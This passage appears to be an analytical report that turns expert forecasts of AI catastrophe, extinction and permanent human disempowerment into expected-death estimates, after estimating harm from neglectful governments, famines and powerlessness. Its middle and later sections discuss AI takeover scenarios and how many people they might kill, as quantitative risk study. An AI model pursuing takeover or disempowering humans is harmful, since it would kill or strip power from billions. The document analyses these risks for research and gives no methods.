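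| Rise in death rate | Extra deaths a year | Over 30 years | Loss of life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 1.35 million | 7 months |
| 10% | 90,000 | 2.7 million | 13 months |
| 17% (loss of the democratic gain) | 153,000 | 4.6 million | 22 months |

The range of 5 to 10 percent is an assumption. The evidence makes it plausible for a government that neglects people without starving or killing them, but it would be far too low for a worse one. At the rate of North Korea's famine, a country of this size would have about 400,000 extra deaths a year.

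The 30-year totals include many early deaths among old people who would have died within the 30 years anyway. If the country had 1.25 million births a year and a normal life expectancy of 80, a permanent 10 percent rise in death rates would eventually leave its population only about 1.4 million smaller, half the 2.7 million in the table. Both figures are correct, because the table counts early deaths rather than the reduction in population. For slow harm of this kind, years of life lost is a better measure than either.

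Journalists would not see these deaths happen, because an extra 90,000 deaths among 900,000 would look like slightly more heart attacks and late cancer diagnoses. Researchers would dispute the baseline, as they do for Russia in the 1990s. A government that controlled the statistics could hide the rise completely.

### Healthy years and life satisfaction

Death rates don't measure how people live. One way to include illness is to count healthy years. Researchers weight each condition from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death).

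Healthy years = years lived × (1 − weight)

A woman who lives to 80 and spends her last ten years with an illness weighted at 0.3 has 70 + 10 × 0.7 = 77 healthy years. The measure captures pain and disability, but a healthy person in a prison camp would score the same as a healthy person at home.

Life-satisfaction surveys, which ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, can capture more of that difference. Researchers multiply the score by the number of years lived. This assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone and at every level, which nobody can verify. People also get used to bad conditions, and in a police state they may be afraid to give a low score.

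Germany allows a rare comparison because it was divided between two political systems for four decades. Life expectancy in the communist East and the democratic West was similar until the mid-1970s. West Germans then began to live longer, largely because fewer of them died of heart disease, which fits Bollyky and colleagues' findings. By 1990, life expectancy was about three years lower in the East. East Germans also rated their lives about one point lower in the early 1990s, according to the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey.

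To compare the losses in lifespan and satisfaction using rounded figures, suppose a West German lives 75 years at a satisfaction of 7, and an East German lives 72 years at a satisfaction of 6.

| Loss for one East German | Calculation | Satisfaction points × years |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter life | 3 years × 7 points | 21 |
| Lower satisfaction while alive | 72 years × 1 point | 72 |

On this reckoning, more than three-quarters of the harm fell on people while they were alive, and a count of deaths would miss it.

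The comparison probably exaggerates how much harm the regime did. The survey first covered East Germany in June 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen, and many East Germans soon lost their jobs. Some of the gap in satisfaction therefore reflects the economic collapse rather than the dictatorship. East Germany was also poorer from the start, and millions of mostly younger people had left before the wall went up in 1961. Even if the dictatorship caused only a third of the gap, the lost satisfaction would still slightly outweigh the loss from shorter lives.

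### Illness among famine survivors

When a disaster kills a large share of the population, the balance between deaths and harm to survivors is very different. People whose mothers starved early in pregnancy are about twice as likely as others to develop schizophrenia in adulthood. Researchers first found this among people born after the Dutch famine of 1944–45, and studies of China's famine of 1959–61 gave similar results.

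In *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, Ó Gráda, Li and Lumey (2023) assumed that 0.5 percent of people normally develop schizophrenia and that exposure to famine before birth doubles this rate. In China, about 40 million babies were exposed, which gives 200,000 extra cases, or 160,000 after allowing for those who died before they were old enough to fall ill.

| Famine | Deaths | Extra cases of schizophrenia | Cases as a share of deaths |
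|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1959–61 | 30 million | 160,000 | 0.53% |
| Netherlands, 1944–45 | 20,000 | 62 | 0.31% |
| Ireland, 1846–50 | 1 million | 3,000 | 0.30% |
| Ukraine, 1932–33 | 3.6 million | 2,400 | 0.07% |
| Leningrad, 1941–43 | 700,000 | 400 | 0.06% |

The shares are small because schizophrenia is rare and few babies are born during a famine. In Leningrad, births fell from 66,604 in 1940 to 12,987 in 1942.

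The result is similar when measured in healthy years lost. People with schizophrenia die about 15 years early on average. If they also live 35 years with an illness given a disability weight of 0.6, each person loses 36 healthy years, and the 160,000 Chinese cases total 5.8 million. If each of the 30 million people who died lost 30 years, the deaths total 900 million lost years, so the schizophrenia adds less than 1 percent.

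Several studies also link China's famine to type 2 diabetes, which is far more common than schizophrenia. If exposure before birth raised the lifetime risk by three percentage points among 32 million survivors, it would cause almost a million extra cases. The evidence for this link is weaker than for schizophrenia, because some studies compare people born during the famine with people born after it, who are younger and so less likely to have diabetes yet. Ó Gráda and colleagues accept that exposure before birth does harm, but think popular claims about its scale are greatly exaggerated. Their estimates also leave out grief, stunted growth and the effects on people who were already children or adults.

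### Could people without power live longer?

AI might improve medicine so much that people who had lost all political influence would still outlive people today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the forecasting panel's predictions from June and July 2026. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023.

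A small amount of neglect could cancel that difference of more than a million lives a year. At 9 deaths per 1,000 people, a world of 8 billion has 72 million deaths a year, so a 2 percent rise in the death rate would cause more deaths than the progress against these three diseases would prevent.

The forecast gains in life expectancy are harder to offset. Life expectancy in the United States is now 79 years, and the median expert expected it to reach 85 by 2100 with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress. By the rule that the risk of death doubles every eight years of age, neglect would have to make death rates 2.4 times as high to cancel the ten-year gain from rapid progress. A government that let death rates rise by 10 percent would remove only about one of those years.

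Whether such a government has caused any deaths depends on the baseline. Its people would live much longer than people do today, but they would die about a year earlier than people in a democracy with the same medicine. In a country of 100 million, that would mean tens of thousands of early deaths each year. The comparison with a democracy is the right one for judging the harm done by the loss of power, because the medical progress comes from AI and not from the dictatorship.

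The forecasts don't show that powerless people would share in the gains. The experts were asked about fast and slow AI progress, not about who would be in charge. Many expected the gains in lifespan to go mainly to the rich. Several also thought that deaths from infectious disease remain high less because of a lack of treatments than because of poverty and weak health systems, which a neglectful government would not fix.

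The forecasters did not expect people to be much more satisfied with their lives either. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were around 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI progressed. If that is right, prosperity would do little to make up for any satisfaction people lost along with their influence.

A longer life might still make up for lower satisfaction. An American who lives to 85 at a satisfaction of 7 accumulates 595 points. Someone who lives to 95 but loses a full point to powerlessness, as much as the whole German gap, accumulates 570 and is slightly worse off. If the loss were half a point, the total would be about 618, and the longer life would be better. The two lives break even at a loss of roughly three-quarters of a point. No survey has measured how much satisfaction people would lose if they were healthy and well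 fed but had no influence over their future.

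## From the probability of catastrophe to expected deaths

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two colleagues who lead safety research there publicly backed him, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

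Hubinger's statement implies more than 830 million expected deaths, because he gave a more than 10 percent chance that everyone dies and the world has about 8.3 billion people. Disasters with survivors would add to that total. Marks's phrase can't be converted into expected deaths because it gives no probability and no death toll for the outcomes in brackets. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad. People who use such phrases often mean permanent disempowerment, which might kill billions of people or nobody.

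Other well-known statements have similar gaps. Christiano warned in the same week that "Most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His warning gives a minimum share of deaths but no probability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", but that outcome is unclear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Another Axios article gives the same range as his probability of "doom", a much looser term. Hinton says that anyone who offers such numbers is making a wild guess.

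A survey asks many people the same question, but questions differ so much between surveys that a 2 percent answer in one can imply more expected deaths than a 20 percent answer in another.

### Surveys that ask about deaths

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Eighty of them were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The others were experts on AI and other risks. Hadshar reports two questions about AI. Forecasters estimated the chance that it would kill more than 10 percent of humans within a five-year period, and the chance that it would reduce the population below 5,000, which counted as extinction.

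The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of mass death by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. The two groups' forecasts stayed far apart even though the participants worked in teams, read each other's arguments and wrote down their reasons.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this best saw less danger than the rest. Among experts, the top fifth gave a 3 percent chance of mass death and a 0.24 percent chance of extinction. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right, because the top fifth of experts was five people and predicting colleagues' forecasts is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

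The Forecasting Research Institute used the same 10 percent threshold with its expert panel in May and June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 1 percent chance by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the figures were 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill that many people. Each of these forecasts assumes one speed of progress, so an overall estimate would also depend on how likely each speed is.

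The forecasting group Samotsvety used a much lower threshold in 2024. It asked its members for the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Six forecasters gave estimates from 1 to 40 percent, and the group's combined figure was about 10 percent. The expert panel's figure for rapid progress is the same, but its threshold is about 830 million deaths.

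### Deaths, dollars or lost rights

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can change their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no further measures against it. For 18 of the 24, the average answer was at least 10 percent. The highest average was 21.5 percent (95 percent interval 16.9 to 26.4), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

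Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the ten areas of harm that the experts considered, only one of which is physical harm. The University of Queensland (2026), where some of the researchers work, also presented the thresholds as alternatives in its announcement, but a reader could easily remember only the million deaths.

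Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An AI disaster that cost as much would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study even if it killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also think some experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify.

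The 2026 expert panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. This question equates $100 billion in damage with 50 deaths, whereas the Delphi study equates it with a million. Neither result is much help in estimating how many people would die, because an event that causes $100 billion in damage could kill few people or many. Economic damage is a poor way to grade loss of control for the same reason.

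### Extinction or disempowerment

The most widely quoted figure comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). One question was about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

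Small changes in wording affect the estimates. In the 2022 version of the survey, the typical answer was also 5 percent, but it rose to 10 percent when the question specified that people would lose control of advanced AI (Fortune, 2026). Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely from that cause than from all causes involving AI combined. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

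Who answers matters even more. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a median of about 50 percent to a similar question before the discussion began. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. People who already think the danger is great are more likely to work on it or attend an event about it, so neither group represents expert opinion as a whole.

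Even the safety leaders interpreted the question in different ways. One put the probability of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and did not think disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around. A third thought disempowerment would probably lead to extinction.

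### When mass death is likelier than existential catastrophe

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week debate that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues held in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. The participants debated in writing and in video calls. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 percent.

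"Existential catastrophe" here meant that humanity died out, or that for at least a million years either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The definition excludes a scenario in which AI systems kill half of humanity, take power permanently and run a booming economy with the other half alive. Greenblatt has said that it covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI takeover.

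Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of people within five years. The worried group's median was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent. The sceptics therefore considered mass death about eight times as likely as existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that this is because killing people in remote places is difficult and society might respond successfully once a disaster had become extreme.

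The choice of question therefore changes the sceptics' implied death toll considerably. If everyone dies in an existential catastrophe, a probability of 0.12 percent means about 10 million expected deaths. A 1 percent chance that at least 60 percent of people die means about 50 million expected deaths or more.

The two groups were much closer over a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median probabilities of 40 percent among the worried and 30 percent among the sceptics for extinction, a fall of half in the population, or average wellbeing below 4 out of 10 within the next thousand years. Since low wellbeing alone would count as a bad outcome, these forecasts don't show that the groups agree about the number of deaths.

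### From a probability to a range

A forecast of the probability that a disaster will kill at least a certain number of people sets limits on the expected deaths from such disasters. Expected deaths are lowest if every such disaster only just reaches that threshold and highest if each one kills everyone.

Lowest expected deaths = probability × threshold share × population

Highest expected deaths = probability × population

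With a 10 percent chance that more than 10 percent of people die, the lowest figure for expected deaths is 0.1 × 0.1 × 8.3 billion, or 83 million, and the highest is 830 million. The table shows figures calculated the same way for the other surveys. Where the outcome described in a question could occur without deaths, the lowest figure is zero.

| Outcome | Who answered | Probability | Expected deaths |
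|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60% die within five years, by 2100 | Worried participants, 2023 | 32% | 1.6–2.7 billion |
| Same | Sceptics, 2023 | 1% | 50–83 million |
| Over 10% die within five years, by 2100 | Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 10% | 83–830 million |
| Same | Expert panel, slow AI progress | 2% | 17–166 million |
| Over a million die in one year, within ten years | Samotsvety | 10% | 100,000–830 million |
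| Extinction or disempowerment, by 2100 | AI safety leaders | 25% | 0–2.1 billion |
| Extinction or disempowerment, no date | AI researchers | 5% | 0–415 million |
| A million deaths, $100 billion or intangible harm, by 2030 | Delphi experts (dangerous capabilities) | 21.5% | 0–1.8 billion |

A higher threshold leaves a narrower range of possible death tolls. For the 60 percent question, the highest possible toll is less than twice the lowest, while for the million-death question it is more than 8,000 times the lowest. A survey meant to estimate deaths should therefore ask about several thresholds. The 2022 tournament comes closest to this because it asked the same people about both mass death and extinction.

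### A curve through the 2022 forecasts

The experts' 12 percent probability of mass death is, on its own, consistent with anything from 100 million to 996 million expected deaths. Their 3 percent probability of extinction gives the likelihood of the worst case. Narrowing the range further requires an assumption about how the probability falls between mass death and extinction. The totals that follow are an original calculation from the tournament's medians, and no forecaster has published them.

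A simple assumption is that the probability falls by the same proportion each time the death toll doubles. The severity of wars follows roughly this pattern. If a disaster kills more than 10 percent of people, the chance that it kills more than a share *x* is then:

Chance of exceeding *x* = (*x* / 0.1)^(−*a*)

A larger *a* means that very deadly disasters are rarer relative to those near the threshold. The extinction forecast determines *a*. The experts give catastrophe a 12 percent chance and extinction a 3 percent chance, so the chance at *x* = 1 must be 3/12, or 0.25. Solving 10^(−*a*) = 0.25 gives *a* ≈ 0.60. On this curve, the experts' forecasts imply about a 4.6 percent chance that more than half of humanity dies.

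The average share who die is the area under the curve. Every disaster in this group kills at least 10 percent, and the rest of the area comes from the part between 10 and 100 percent:

Average share = 0.1 + 0.1 × (10^(1−*a*) − 1) / (1 − *a*)

For the experts, the average share is 48 percent. Multiplying this by the 12 percent probability of catastrophe and by 8.3 billion people gives about 475 million expected deaths. For the superforecasters, *a* is about 0.75, the average share is 41 percent, and expected deaths are about 73 million.

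| Forecasts for 2100 | Over 10% die | Extinction | Average share who die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 48% | 475 million |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 41% | 73 million |
| Top-scoring experts | 3% | 0.24% | 31% | 76 million |
| Top-scoring superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% | 26% | 40 million |
| Metaculus | 3.99% | 1.9% | 66% | 217 million |

The last row uses forecasts from the public forecasting website Metaculus, which Hadshar lists for comparison. Its users thought mass death less likely than the experts did, but thought that almost half of such disasters would kill everyone. In an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Hadshar also cites, respondents gave a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people and the same chance that it would cause extinction. Taken literally, those answers mean that any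 AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone, so a smooth curve would be the wrong shape.

The 2026 panel's results don't include an extinction forecast, so they don't determine the curve. Using the 2022 averages of 41 and 48 percent of humanity killed gives roughly 340 to 400 million expected deaths if AI progress is rapid and 70 to 80 million if it is slow. These averages are close to Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill half of humanity, but his average includes takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which the 10 percent threshold excludes.

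### Two peaks instead of a curve

Levin expects an AI takeover to kill either few people or almost everyone. If he is right, a curve gives too much probability to death tolls in between. The table keeps the tournament's probabilities of mass death and extinction and changes only the death toll in disasters that kill more than 10 percent of people but fall short of extinction. The experts gave such disasters a 9 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave them 1.75 percent.

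| Deaths in disasters with survivors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| All kill just over 10% | 324 million | 46 million |
| All kill 15% | 361 million | 53 million |
| Smooth curve (about 30% on average) | 475 million | 73 million |
| Half kill 15% and half kill 95% | 660 million | 111 million |
| All kill nearly everyone | 996 million | 177 million |

The experts' total falls by about a quarter if one peak is at 15 percent and the other at extinction, and rises by more than a third if half of the disasters with survivors come close to extinction. The curve therefore gives a reasonable middle value, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

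The sceptics' answers in 2023 suggest that near-extinction is more likely, relative to extinction, than the superforecasters' curve implies. On that curve, the chance that more than 60 percent of people die is 0.56 percent, about one and a half times the chance of extinction. The sceptics put it at 1 percent, eight times their chance of existential catastrophe. A curve of this kind can't fit both of the sceptics' answers, because it would be so steep that the chance of losing 10 percent of humanity would exceed 100 percent. The sceptics evidently expected the probability to drop sharply just short of extinction, where the last survivors are hard to reach.

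Across all these shapes, the experts' lowest total, 324 million, is almost twice the superforecasters' highest. The two groups disagree about the death toll mostly because they disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

### Combining medians

The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but the curve treats them as if they came from one. Suppose three forecasters give a catastrophe probabilities of 2, 10 and 20 percent, and expect it to kill 90, 15 and 40 percent of people, respectively. The median probability, 10 percent, comes from the second forecaster, and the median death toll, 40 percent, comes from the third.

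| Forecaster | Probability | Share who die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 149 million |
| B | 10% | 15% | 125 million |
| C | 20% | 40% | 664 million |
| Medians multiplied | 10% | 40% | 332 million |

The median forecaster expects 149 million deaths, less than half the number you get by multiplying the medians. To avoid this error, researchers need to calculate expected deaths from each forecaster's answers before combining the results.

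An estimate of expected deaths also depends on whether it uses the median or the mean forecast. The AI researchers' mean of 16.2 percent is more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high answers. Samotsvety's six forecasts for AI were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent, with a mean of 17 percent and a median of 13 percent. The group's own method, which averages the odds on a logarithmic scale, gives just under 10 percent.

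Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability of catastrophe, so someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right would naturally use the mean. But the mean lets one person who answers 99 percent outweigh dozens who answer 1 percent. The median avoids that but ignores how high the high answers are. Even among Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics, who were chosen for their low estimates, the mean was 0.46 percent, almost four times the median.

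### Overlapping causes

Samotsvety's rules allow one event to count under several categories. If an army in a third world war used a biological weapon that AI had invented, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and war. Adding up expected deaths from all three would count each of these victims three times.

Readers could make a similar mistake with the Delphi study. If its 18 most likely catastrophes each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one within five years would be 85 percent. If they were different names for the same few events, it might be little more than 20 percent. The second assumption fits the categories better, since Saeri and colleagues point out that a bioweapon made with AI's help could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons.

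A harder problem, the baseline problem applied to the future, is that some of the deaths might have happened without AI. A war over Taiwan in which both sides used autonomous weapons might have broken out anyway, and AI would then be responsible only for the additional deaths. The 2026 panel's answers give a rough idea of the problem's size. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI-related ones. With slow progress, the median AI risk was 2 percent, and the experts attributed about 30 percent of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of around 7 percent. Both the AI risk and the total are therefore about 8 points higher with rapid progress. Although these figures combine medians, they suggest that the experts expected AI to bring additional catastrophes rather than replace others.

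### Smaller and slower disasters

A 10 percent threshold leaves out every disaster that kills fewer than 830 million people, which would exclude both world wars and China's famine. Extending the curve down to disasters that kill 1 percent of humanity would add about 23 million expected deaths to the superforecasters' total and 90 million to the experts'. But it would also imply a 48 percent chance, on the experts' curve, of an AI disaster that kills more than 83 million people, and the experts never made that forecast. Disasters much smaller than this add little to expected deaths. A 50 percent chance of one that kills a million people would add only half a million.

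The five-year limit may matter more. Suppose governments everywhere neglected their people and the world's death rate, about 8 per 1,000 a year, rose by a tenth. About 6.6 million more people would die each year, or 199 million over 30 years. In any five-year period, the extra deaths would be less than half a percent of the population, too few to meet the threshold in any survey with a five-year limit. A 10 percent chance of such neglect would mean about 20 million expected deaths, more than a quarter of the superforecasters' total for sudden catastrophes.

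The wording also leaves unclear whether ordinary deaths count towards the 10 percent threshold. About 4 percent of humanity dies in any five years without a catastrophe. If forecasters included those deaths, a disaster at the threshold would cause only about 500 million excess deaths, and the minimum expected deaths for a 10 percent probability of catastrophe would drop from 83 million to 50 million. Most forecasters probably thought only of people the catastrophe would kill.

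Population growth, by contrast, raises expected deaths. The United Nations expects the world to have about 10 billion people in the second half of the century, so a catastrophe near 2100 would kill roughly a fifth more people than one that killed the same share of the population today. Most of the victims would be people not yet born.

### How old the forecasts are

The tournament's participants finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and they underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

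After the tournament, the organisers asked many of the same people what they would forecast if AI could replace human labour, or had transformed the world as profoundly, by 2070. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. If the superforecasters' chance of mass death rose in the same proportion, the expected deaths implied by their forecasts would increase from 73 million to about 320 million. That is close to the 340 to 400 million implied by the 2026 panel's forecasts for rapid progress, although the panel's median expert gave mass death a slightly lower probability than the tournament's experts had. Different expectations about how soon such AI would arrive explain only a small part of the gap between the two groups in 2022, because the experts' median chance of extinction was about nine times the superforecasters'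 in the original forecasts and six times when both groups assumed such AI by 2070.
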